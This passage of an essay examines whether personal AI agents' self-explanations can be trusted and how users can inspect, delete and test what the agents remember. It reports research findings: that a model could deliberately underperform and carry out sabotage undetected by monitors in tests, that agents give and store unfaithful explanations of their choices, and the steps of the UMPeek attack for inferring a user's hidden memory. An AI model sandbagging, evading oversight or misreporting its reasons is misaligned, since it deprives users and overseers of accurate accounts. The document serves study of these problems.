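1. A dispatcher identifies the type of question. Users can ask about motivation, status, history, plans, the order of tasks, timing, or the source of a procedure.
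2. A component called a wrapper queries SPARK about its own state. It asks which intentions are current, which procedure led to each one, and which preconditions held before that procedure began. SPARK can also report how a procedure was written or learned and what alternatives it had at an earlier decision.
3. The wrapper saves the answers in a database whose format doesn't depend on SPARK, so a different task manager would need only a new wrapper.
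4. A generator builds a formal proof that the agent is carrying out the task. The proof has three supports. Relevance means that approval serves a goal the user already accepts, here buying the laptop. Applicability means that the conditions for starting were met, so the quotes are in. Termination concerns the conditions for stopping, and here the form is still unsigned.
5. ICEE selects the part of the proof that suits the question. For a simple "why", it may name only the larger goal.
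6. It suggests follow-up questions, such as why the task is taking so long or which sources the agent used.

The proof format can also record where each piece of information came from, so a user could ask in the same dialogue for the source behind a reason or how the agent acquired the procedure.

### What CALO's users asked for

McGuinness and colleagues interviewed ten people at SRI who had used CALO for about two weeks, to learn what affected their trust in the assistant and what questions they would like to ask it. Most users, whatever their technical background, disliked how opaque it was. They mistrusted results when they couldn't see the reasoning, and they checked even results that looked reasonable. Many also said they didn't know whether to trust a result because they didn't know which information CALO had used. These users said they would need to do little or no further checking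 if they could see the sources.

Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) published results from CALO's test users in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* and warned that people would make little use of such agents without trusting them. The early interviews are weak evidence because all ten users came from an institute that was helping to build CALO and knew in advance that the interviewers would ask about trust. They also reported what they thought would help, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect. Their wish to skip the checking is a little worrying. It was reasonable with ICEE, whose explanations came from the records used to run the agent, but a false explanation could lead users to skip the same checks.

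### Why this does not carry over to a language model

ICEE could give true reasons because SPARK acted on the same records that ICEE read. If three quotes were a precondition for seeking approval, SPARK would not start seeking approval without them. The agent could still hold a false belief or have learned a bad procedure, but ICEE would then report that belief or procedure, which is what a user needs to correct it.

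Researchers are still developing this approach. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build explanations from execution logs by linking each event to its closest cause, so that an action is linked to an intention and an intention to a goal. The prototype is for developers and designers. The paper leaves the level for ordinary users and the extension to agents built on language models to future work.

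That extension will be difficult. An agent built on a language model may also have a goal, a plan and a reason for each tool call, but these are all text in the model's context window, and nothing forces the agent's next action to follow from the plan. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents' plans and stated reasons for using tools may be plausible justifications that don't determine the outcome, and adds that agents can store such unfaithful reasoning in memory.

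Storing a false explanation makes the problem worse in a long-lived agent. Suppose Nadia's agent writes after the dinner that it avoided seafood because she doesn't care for it. By the next month, this invented reason could be a memory entry about her tastes, with a date and a source, and influence bookings that have nothing to do with Omar.

Some parts of a modern agent still work like SPARK. If a program outside the model stops every payment above 100 euros until Nadia confirms it, the agent can truthfully cite N1 as the reason it stopped. But the model makes the choices Nadia is most likely to ask about, such as which restaurant to book and what to write to it.

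### Does the model mention what changed its decision?

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from 2023 onwards that gave early reasons to doubt models' explanations of their own answers. Turpin and co-authors found that these explanations left out features of the question that had influenced the answer. Lanham and co-authors deleted parts of a model's written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the answers did not reliably depend on the reasoning. A year later, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness varied with the model and the task, and concluded that people cannot generally trust such explanations.

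To measure faithfulness, Cheah and colleagues insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model changes its decision. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model picks "to be helpful" as the motive. When the question says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model switches to "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. If the insertion hadn't changed the decision, a faithful explanation should leave it out. Their score is the correlation, over many questions, between whether the insertion changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentions every insertion or none of them scores zero.

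They then trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Ordinary training on labelled examples taught the models to predict which insertions would change their own decisions, with a correlation above 0.66, but their explanations still failed to mention those insertions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the right mentions raised the explanation score from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a type of question the models had not trained on. The skill transferred poorly between neutral phrases and hints about the user's opinion. Even so, the result suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate abilities, and that a vendor could train for disclosure.

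### A more favourable measurement

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that many of the older tests look for failures that become rarer as models improve. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases drawn from real data about subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Five other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without. The measure is

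gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, for instance, it removes a third of the errors, and the gain is 33 per cent. All 18 models had gains of between 11 and 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanation also helped more than another model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

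Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, however, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Most of these failures had little to do with hidden prejudice. In the income task, for example, the models were worse at explaining how they used education and occupation than how they used sex or race.

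This is the best evidence in favour of asking an agent for its reasons, but the tasks were single yes-or-no decisions, with no store of memories and no tools. Information can also help predict something without explaining it, as Arnold and colleagues show with a flagpole. One can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Likewise, an agent's reply could help Nadia predict its next booking without naming what caused the last one.

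### Reports that change when nothing has

Agents also report on their own state, such as "I'm confident this fits" or "I'm stuck". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when only the wording around the agent changes. Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a validator that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each tool call, the models also had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

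In the main condition, the models also had a tool described as clearing their internal state and restoring it to baseline. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, they had a neutral tool for checking the system's status. Szeider ran each model ten times in each condition and added 120 runs with variations. None of the 200 runs completed the task.

After the models used the fake reset, their strain rating fell by an average of 1.17 points.

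| Model | Change after the fake reset | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The neutral tool matters because a model might use any tool when its rating is at a peak, and the rating would then fall anyway. Across the models, the fake reset lowered ratings by about 0.87 points more than the neutral tool did, although the difference could be due to chance for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low. Most of the effect came from the tool's description. When Szeider kept the description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points.

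He also told the models that the talk of strain and baselines was cosmetic, and told them to report only on the task. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Claude never used the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a comparison.

Szeider offers two readings. The models may have produced text to fit the suggestion of relief, with no change in their internal state. Or the description may have changed that state, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the models then reported their new state accurately. His data don't show which reading is correct, but on either one the ratings were no guide to progress on the task.

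The experiment concerns reports of a state, so it doesn't show that agents give false reasons for their choices. It does affect how far users can trust an agent's stated confidence. If a booking service replies "preferences verified", Nadia's agent may report more confidently that the restaurant suits Omar, even if nobody verified anything. Szeider suggests testing an agent's stated confidence with such messages before relying on it.

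### An objection to the tests themselves

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper with no experiments. It casts doubt on both models' accounts of themselves and the usual ways of testing those accounts. Most tests change the input and check whether the output changes. The paper argues that these tests rely on three assumptions that language models violate.

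Tests of whether an explanation is true of an agent's behaviour assume that the same system, given the same input, reasons and answers in the same way. But a language model's answers and explanations both vary between runs, so a single run proves little. The tests also assume that similar inputs lead to similar decisions. But a missing comma can change a model's answer, and so can asking for an explanation, so a tester who changes part of the input may mistake this sensitivity for the influence of that part. A third assumption is that each part of the input contributes separately. A model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or react to an artificial edit because it looks odd.

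These criticisms apply to some of the results above. Mayne and colleagues took one answer per case, so their figures include some random variation. They used real records, which avoids unnatural edits, whereas Cheah and colleagues inserted phrases into existing questions. But the objections are mostly reasons to test more carefully, with repeated runs, natural changes and a harmless rewording for comparison. They don't show that faithfulness can't be tested. If an agent names the allergy notes as its reason, but removing them never affects its choice over many runs, the explanation is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues reach the same verdict when a model's explanation credits certain words but its answer is the same without them.

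They also state that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That is hard to reconcile with Mayne and colleagues' finding that models explain themselves better than stronger outside models do. Models appear to have partial, unreliable access, and a user can't tell which replies benefit from it.

### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model produces this text while working on the task, which is an advantage over an explanation given afterwards. Mayne and colleagues found that it helped prediction in much the same way as explanations written for users. Developers also use it for oversight. Monitorability is how well a person or another program can detect from this reasoning what a model is doing, especially when the model is misbehaving.

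In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The accompanying system card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

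OpenAI notes that the findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. In its own evaluations, Astra also breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol does. So these results don't show that an agent running on Astra would conceal its reasons for booking a restaurant, but they do mean that a reader should give less weight to what the reasoning leaves out. If the reasoning never mentions N2, the model may have overlooked the rule, or it may have considered it without writing that down.

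Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information repeatedly through the same layers. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

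When the vendor of a long-lived agent replaces its model, the agent's written reasoning can become a poorer guide to what the agent did and why.

### Acting on an imperfect explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful even if it isn't a literal account of a model's reasoning. It can put a technical finding into ordinary language, or bring out assumptions that a person can dispute. When an agent acts on its own, its explanation can help people audit and contest the decision, a quality they call actionability. But they maintain that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon."

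That limit seems slightly too strict, because whether it should apply depends on what the user does next. Suppose the agent cites the allergy, and this reminds Nadia that Omar's doctor has since ruled it out. Correcting the notes is worthwhile whether or not they affected the booking. But if she uses the reply to predict what the agent will do next time, it matters whether they did.

In the case where the reply is false, Nadia asks why there was no seafood, and the agent answers that Omar is allergic to shellfish. Omar does have this allergy, but the agent had searched only for places within a short walk of the station because of Nadia's train, and none of them specialised in seafood. The allergy notes were in the context window but did not affect the result.

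Nadia is now confident that the agent keeps Omar away from shellfish. Three weeks later she asks it to book a dinner across town, with no train to catch, and it chooses an oyster bar.

She could have checked the October reply against four things, starting with the cheapest:

- the stored entries and their original sources, to see whether Omar really said he was allergic;
- the log of what the retriever fetched, to see whether M1 or M2 reached the model before it chose;
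- the search request and its results, to see whether there was a seafood restaurant to leave out;
- a counterfactual test without the allergy notes.

The first two checks would have supported the false reply, since the allergy was real and the notes were in the context window. The search results would have shown that it was false, because the agent can't have rejected an oyster bar that was never on the list. If the list had included an oyster bar, only the counterfactual test could have shown whether the reply was true. For that test, Nadia would have had to remove M1 and M2 together and repeat the run often enough to rule out chance.

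## Inspecting, correcting and deleting what the agent holds

To run that test, Nadia has to know that M1 and M2 exist, find them, and remove them. Whether she can do this depends on how much of its memory the agent shows her and on what happens when she presses delete.

### Scrutability

A user model is the picture of a person that a system builds to adapt to them. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) argues that users should be able to examine the model, see where each part came from, and control it, which Kay calls scrutability. In her example, Jane reads a personalised electronic newspaper whose model of her records that she likes Flipper films. Jane should be able to find that entry and see the evidence for it, which might be her own high ratings of children's films about animals or her orders from an online film service. Kay's group at the University of Sydney developed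 a way of storing user models that lets the interface trace each entry to its sources and to the system's interpretation of them.

An explanation covers one action, such as the Friday booking. Scrutability means Nadia can inspect everything the agent holds about her, including entries that have not influenced anything yet, so she can fix a mistake before it does harm. An agent could offer either without the other. It might show her M1, M2 and M3 in full but give a false reason for avoiding seafood, or it might give the true reason for that one dinner and show her nothing else.

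With current agents, it is less clear what the user should be able to see, because the store and the user model can differ. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses "user model" for whatever information about the user the system assembles to guide a decision. That may be a few retrieved notes, a written profile, or a string of numbers that nobody can read. So even a complete list of Nadia's notes may not show her what the agent infers from them.

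### What ChatGPT recorded about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. They were recruited through the research platform Prolific, and each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of active use. The participants used their right of access under European data-protection law to obtain their chat histories, then donated them. ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool, and the tool's replies appear in these histories. Dash and colleagues searched for the replies and traced each one to the saved entry and the user message before it. They found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 people.

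Only 84 entries, about 4 per cent, followed a message with wording such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent unprompted. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a keyword search misses requests that are phrased differently. The search terms they list are also in English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the search missed four out of five requests, ChatGPT would have created about 80 per cent of the entries unprompted.

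GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then sorted the entries by content. It labelled 28 per cent of them as containing personal data, as European law defines it, and 7 per cent as containing specially protected data, most often about health. About a third of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy was for ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. These figures are rough because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on a sample.

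It also found psychological information in 52 per cent of the entries, and agreed with the annotators on this category 93 per cent of the time. The category is very broad. It includes a note that a user has been feeling lonely, but also any preference, wish or goal, and such "desires" appear in 73 per cent of the psychological entries. Much of the 52 per cent is probably ordinary information that a personal agent needs to do its job.

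Dash and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. The 84 per cent is the average share of an entry's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history. That history includes memories ChatGPT had saved earlier, so a mistaken entry could count as support for a later copy of itself. When they compared entries only with the message that triggered them, the overlap was 47 per cent. Overlap is also a poor test of whether an entry is true. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

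GPT-4o's judgements of whether each entry followed from the user's history are more useful. It rated 77 per cent of the entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair because the evidence was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see.

The sample is small, mostly male, and almost entirely from the United States and Europe. The study covers only one product and doesn't measure how often a stored entry changed a later reply.

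Dash and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive facts out of memory. Their tool, Attribution Shield, rewrites a message before the user sends it, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about ways to quit. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94 per cent of the rewrites less revealing. This suits someone who wants advice, but it wouldn't help with Nadia's dinner, because the agent has to know that Omar can't eat shellfish.

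### What the assistants now show

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two displays. The memory summary gives an overview of what ChatGPT may use to personalise its replies, and users can type corrections into it. The Sources panel, which may appear below a reply, lists items that contributed to personalisation, such as a past chat, saved memory, file or email. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the panel may not show every factor behind a reply. If M2 appears in neither, Nadia still can't conclude that the agent lacks it or didn't use it. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it decides that an item contributed, so it would be safer for her to read the panel as a list of what the system retrieved.

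Google's Gemini can generate a bulleted summary of what it has learned about the user, sorted by subject, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. The user can rewrite or delete any line, and Gemini keeps a dated history of the changes. Only paying subscribers in the United States have the summary. A dated history is valuable in a long-lived agent because it can show a user that she changed a note herself two years ago. But if the history keeps the old wording, it will still contain any fact she deletes from the summary.

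Anthropic changed Claude's memory on 25 August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported. Users can now see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic, and edit or delete any of it, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health unless users switch them on. In the dinner example, if this default covers a friend's allergy, it protects Omar's privacy, but the agent may forget to keep him away from shellfish.

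Ding and colleagues found in Microsoft's public documentation that Copilot users can ask what it remembers, change or remove memories, and turn memory off, though an employer's settings affect whether the feature is available. Asking the assistant is a weaker check than reading the stored memories, because a model generates the answer and may leave things out. Overall, Ding and colleagues found that companies usually let people edit or disable memory but rarely show which records a memory came from, what permission applied when the system saved it, or which external actions it influenced.

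### Five operations that are easy to confuse

Suppose Omar asks Nadia to remove his allergy from her agent's memory, or tells her that his doctor has ruled the allergy out. Product menus offer several operations with similar names but very different effects.

| Operation | What Nadia does | What remains | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Archives the March chat | M1, M2 and the chat | Nothing changes except her list of chats |
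| Stop mentioning | Tells the agent not to bring up the allergy | M1, M2 and the chat | The agent may still act on it silently |
| Correct | Rewrites M1 to say the doctor ruled it out | M2 and the chat, with the old claim | The agent may follow either version |
| Delete an entry | Deletes M1 | M2 and the chat | The agent still avoids shellfish because of M2 |
| Delete every source and derived record | Deletes M1, M2, the chat and all copies | Whatever the restaurant kept | The agent no longer knows about the allergy |

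ChatGPT's version of the second operation is a button labelled "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says the button reduces future references to the information but leaves the original source in place. That description leaves unclear whether the information can still affect choices that ChatGPT makes without mentioning it. If an agent keeps using the note about Omar's allergy, he hasn't got what he asked for, but if it stops using the note and he really is allergic, it may book him a table at an oyster bar.

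A correction can also fail to last. If Nadia corrects M1 but leaves the March chat unchanged, a summariser that later rereads the chat may write a new M2 that repeats the old claim.

A fact can also remain after the user deletes it. ChatGPT stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, so deleting one leaves the other. Switching memory off keeps the chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user switches it on again. To remove a fact completely, the user has to check the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. Disconnecting an app stops future access but leaves earlier conversations that used its content. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The user must carry out full deletion by hand, and OpenAI describes no way for her to check that it is complete.

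### Making a deletion reach the copies

Deletion propagation means that the software itself carries a deletion through to everything derived from the deleted item. Ding and colleagues count summaries, cached prompts and embeddings (the lists of numbers a retriever uses to search by meaning) among these derived items. They find that many memory systems instead have the retriever rank old entries lower over time. Those entries are still stored, and the right query will retrieve them.

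Among the methods they survey, the most thorough one withdraws first and rebuilds afterwards. Applied to the part of the March chat about the allergy, it would work like this:

1. The system marks that part as deleted, so nothing can use it.
2. It follows the provenance records forward to everything derived from it, including M2.
3. It withdraws all of those records at once, before trying to repair any of them.
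4. It rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. If the chat also covered Omar's new job, the new M2 keeps the job and leaves out the allergy.
5. It returns a rebuilt record to use only after checking it.

All this depends on knowing which record came from which. If the summariser did not keep its sources, step 2 has no links to follow. M1 would be a problem even in a careful system, because Nadia typed it herself. The software may have no link between her note and the chat, and would then have to detect that they concern the same fact. Current systems do badly at following such dependencies. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark by Jung and co-authors that tests whether updates and removals reach dependent entries, on which systems scored 3 per cent on one type of task and 1 per cent on another.

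A tombstone eases the conflict between deleting a note and keeping a trace of what the agent read. It records that an item existed and that someone deleted it, and it need not repeat the content. With a tombstone in the trace, Nadia could still learn that the booking drew on an entry she has since deleted, and the agent would not have to keep Omar's diagnosis. This is impossible if the log stores the content and forbids any later change.

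### Undoing what followed

Suppose Omar was joking in March and has never had an allergy. By autumn the agent has told three restaurants about the allergy, passed over a dozen others, and inferred that Nadia dislikes seafood. Deleting M1 and M2 corrects none of this. A rollback would have to find the decisions based on those two entries and repair them where possible, which requires every action to link to the records behind it.

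Some repairs follow a pattern from database design called a saga, in which each step of a task has a matching step that compensates for it, such as a cancellation for a booking or a refund for a payment. A message that somebody has already read has no matching step, so the agent can at best send a correction.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new damage. Ding and colleagues describe agents that return to a saved state and then resend an earlier request in slightly different form. The outside service treats the request as new, so the agent may pay twice or reuse a permission it had already used up. Nadia's agent, restored to last week's memory, might find no reservation for Friday and book a second table. It might also recover a note she had deleted since then. To prevent the double booking, the agent needs a record of its outside actions that survives the restoration, so that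 it can look up the earlier result instead of sending the request again. The tombstones also have to survive so that the deleted note stays deleted.

### What memory systems expose for recovery

Ding and colleagues built a pilot test of these abilities, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP-v0). It feeds a memory system a series of events containing a fault, such as a restart, a conflict between two people, a withdrawn permission or an instruction from an untrusted source. It then asks neutral questions, and a program checks the answers against fixed rules. Across nine fault patterns, the program checks 15 duties, such as recording a deletion, reporting the permission now in force, and logging a rollback. It also makes 41 checks for leaks, such as a deleted value that is still visible. Duties and leaks are scored separately because a system that remembers nothing can't leak anything.

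| System | Duties met, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Stored text, most recent events first | 7 | 40 |
| Stored text, whole history in the window | 7 | 40 |
| Stored text, search by meaning | 7 | 40 |
| Extracted facts, in the style of Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0's own software, run locally | 3 | 36 |

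The three systems that store text met the duties a model can fulfill by reading, such as recognizing that the user had deleted something. They failed to track the current permission, block a task whose permission had lapsed, report a conflict, or log a rollback. Extracting facts worsened the results because it dropped details about permissions and deletions. The Mem0 set-up still retrieved a billing address after the user had deleted it.

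The pilot is small, and its design favours this outcome. The reference program gets full marks by applying the same rules that the test checks, so its score shows only that a system can meet the duties. The other systems have no place to store a permission's status or a log of rollbacks, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try adding one. They also ran these systems with small language models (3 to 8 billion parameters), and a much stronger model might work out the current permission from the full history. Ding and colleagues caution against reading the results as a ranking of products. The pilot also checks only whether a system logs a rollback, not whether the recovery succeeds.

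### Inferring the memory from the agent's choices

An agent that hides its memory from everyone still reveals some of it by acting on it. Li and colleagues studied this as an attack, which they call UMPeek. The attacker is someone the agent deals with on its user's behalf, such as a service provider or a colleague, and can only send it ordinary requests. In their example, the attacker works out that a user is vegetarian:

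1. The attacker asks for a restaurant and says nothing about diet.
2. The agent leaves out places that mainly serve meat, so the attacker forms the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian.
3. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice again.
4. The attacker switches to another task, such as ordering catering, and again leaves diet open. If the agent picks vegetarian food here too, the first choice probably wasn't a quirk of the local restaurants.
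5. The attacker keeps only the claims that the agent's behaviour supports and does not contradict.

Li and colleagues compared UMPeek with seven other attacks on four benchmarks, using three kinds of user model. Its overall score for recovering information was more than six times that of the next best attack. Part of that margin is expected because earlier attacks mostly target stored text, which these user models may not contain. UMPeek also recovered the most information on three commercial memory services. Defences that altered individual replies left much of the information recoverable. Stricter controls that took earlier requests into account reduced the leak but made the agent less useful to its owner.

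A colleague who often arranges lunches through Nadia's agent could learn about Omar's allergy by noticing that the agent refuses shellfish whenever he is coming. A filter on outgoing messages wouldn't catch this, because no message would mention his health.

Nadia could use the same method to check a deletion. If she removes M1, M2 and the chat, and the agent still avoids seafood when it plans several different kinds of meal with Omar, some record has probably survived. If the agent stops avoiding seafood, that is weaker evidence that the deletion worked, because a surviving record might affect the agent only in a situation she didn't try.

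### Will anyone look?

These controls help only if people use them, and the evidence from Kay's university is discouraging. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes Tutor, a teaching system that adapted its lessons to each student and let them see how. Of 113 students who registered, 29 per cent explored the adaptation, and 27 per cent of those, about nine people, checked what the system had included or left out. In a later test of a redesigned version, three of five participants needed help to find the link to the explanation of how the system had adapted a page. Most of them understood the explanation once they had it open. The system's entire user model was a page of the student's answers, far simpler than what a personal agent accumulates.

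These studies are over twenty years old and concern a course, where a wrong guess about the student does little harm. People may check what an agent holds about them more often when it spends their money. But I see no reason to expect most users to read hundreds of entries in case one is wrong.

 Their reading can't be the main protection.

Scrutability is still useful if people look only when something has gone wrong, as Nadia would after hearing what her agent told the restaurant. Even if she had never opened the settings before, she would need to see the entry and its source, and to have a delete function that works. The few people who do look can also help the rest. Dash and colleagues could count ChatGPT's unprompted memories only because 80 people obtained their records and shared them.

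For everyone else, more depends on what the agent stores by default and when it shows an entry. A question just before the agent acts would reach people who never open a settings page. Before writing to the restaurant, Nadia's agent could show her M1 and ask whether it may pass on the allergy. Asking about every entry would be a nuisance, but the agent could ask only about health or money entries that it is about to send outside its own store.

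## Testing the effect of changing a source or a module

Before Nadia deletes M1, she may want to know whether its absence would change anything. She can find out with a counterfactual test, in which the agent handles an old request again with one thing changed. The change can be a missing note or a new module, such as a newer language model.

### Observing an entry and removing it

A log in which the agent avoided seafood at every dinner for which the retriever fetched M1 doesn't prove that M1 had any effect. The retriever fetches M1 when Omar is coming, and Nadia may usually meet Omar near the station, where no restaurant specialises in seafood. Her request would then explain both the retrieval of M1 and the choice of restaurant. To rule this out, somebody has to remove M1 while keeping the request and everything else the same.

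The result also depends on where Nadia removes M1. If she takes it out of the store, the retriever searches again and may replace it with something else, perhaps a note that mussels once made her ill. This test predicts what deleting M1 would do. If she instead removes M1 from the text that was already in the context window, she learns whether it influenced that particular decision.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, connect the two with a formula. For a given request,

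effect of storing an entry = chance that the retriever fetches it × effect once it is in the window

If the retriever never fetches the entry, the product is zero, however useful the entry would have been. This is common: the retriever never fetched 54 per cent of the entries that the agent needed to answer correctly on LongMemEval (61 of 113), and 67 per cent on LoCoMo. When Behnam and Wang removed entries from the store at random, the text that reached the model stayed the same 52 per cent of the time. So a score near zero may mean that an entry is useless, or that the model never saw it. If M1 scores zero because the model never saw it, Nadia needs a better retriever, and deleting M1 would make things worse.

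Behnam and Wang address this by reserving some of the six places in the window for entries drawn at random with known probabilities, then comparing the agent's average score with and without each entry. This improved their ability to tell needed entries from unneeded ones from 0.54 to 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing entries from the store worked about as well for those the retriever fetched reliably. Behnam and Wang acknowledge that the random entries could worsen individual answers. In Nadia's agent, a random entry could push out the allergy note, so such experiments should be run in replays, not in real bookings.

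### Running the test

For the Friday dinner, a test would go like this:

1. Freeze the state. Save the memory, the request, the agent's instructions, the model version and its settings, the date, and every reply that a tool gave.
2. Change one thing, for instance by removing M1.
3. Run the agent with simulated outside effects. The booking tool returns a made-up confirmation, and no restaurant receives a message.
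4. Repeat the run many times, both with the change and without it.
5. Compare what the agent did, such as which restaurant it booked and what it disclosed. Differences in wording don't matter here.

The unchanged version needs fresh runs too, because the original booking is only one of the outcomes that could have occurred.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe software for the freezing and the simulation. A developer marks each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next, and Chronicle saves the input and output at that point. In a later replay, some points run live while the others return their saved outputs. In one of the six incidents they test, an agent was supposed to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but it read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000, worth about $190,000. They kept the model's recorded sell order, ran the trading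 tool live with a new check, and confirmed that the check would have blocked the sale. Replaying every point from the record couldn't have shown this, because the replay would have returned the trading tool's saved output without running the new check.

Recording adds 23 millionths of a second and at most 1.44 kilobytes per point, so an agent could record every action. But all six incidents use a fixed stand-in for the language model, so the tests don't show how well the method works with a real one. Chronicle also saves only a tool's inputs and outputs. If a tool reads a clock or a database internally, running it again with the same input may give a different result.

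### Scoring M1, M2 and M3

Let v = 1 if the agent leaves out seafood restaurants and v = 0 if it doesn't. Suppose repeated runs show that v = 1 whenever M1 or M2 is in the window, and v = 0 otherwise. The train entry, M3, doesn't affect v, though it mattered to the derivation formula for the whole booking, which included the time.

The simplest score is leave-one-out, which is v with all the entries minus v with one of them missing. Without M1, the agent still has M2, so M1 scores 1 − 1 = 0. M2 also scores 0 because M1 remains, and M3 scores 0 because it has no effect on v. Yet the agent would not have avoided seafood if both notes on the allergy had been missing.

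The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by considering every order in which the entries could arrive. Each entry gets credit for the change in v when it joins those already present, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all the orders. Three entries have six orders:

| Order of arrival | v after each arrival | Entry that changes v |
|---|---|---|
| M1, M2, M3 | 1, 1, 1 | M1 |
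| M1, M3, M2 | 1, 1, 1 | M1 |
| M2, M1, M3 | 1, 1, 1 | M2 |
| M2, M3, M1 | 1, 1, 1 | M2 |
| M3, M1, M2 | 0, 1, 1 | M1 |
| M3, M2, M1 | 0, 1, 1 | M2 |

M1 changes v in three of the six orders, M2 in the other three, and M3 in none. Their Shapley values are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Shapley values always add up to the difference between v with all entries and v with none, which is 1 here.

For larger sets, one can group the orders by which entries came before entry i. With n entries in total,

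Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other entries, and |S| is the number of entries in S.

### What the scores tell Nadia

M1's leave-one-out score of 0 correctly indicates that deleting M1 alone would not change the dinner. But adding such scores together can mislead Nadia. If she deletes both M1 and its backup because each scores 0, the agent may book an oyster bar. She also can't use the zeros to distinguish M1, which has a backup, from M3, which is irrelevant.

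The Shapley values make that distinction, but they don't predict what a deletion would do. Suppose the agent were more cautious and avoided seafood only if two entries agreed about the allergy. Whichever of M1 and M2 arrived later would then change v, so the Shapley values would again be 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But deleting either note would now change the dinner.

| | One allergy entry is enough | The agent needs both |
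|---|---|---|
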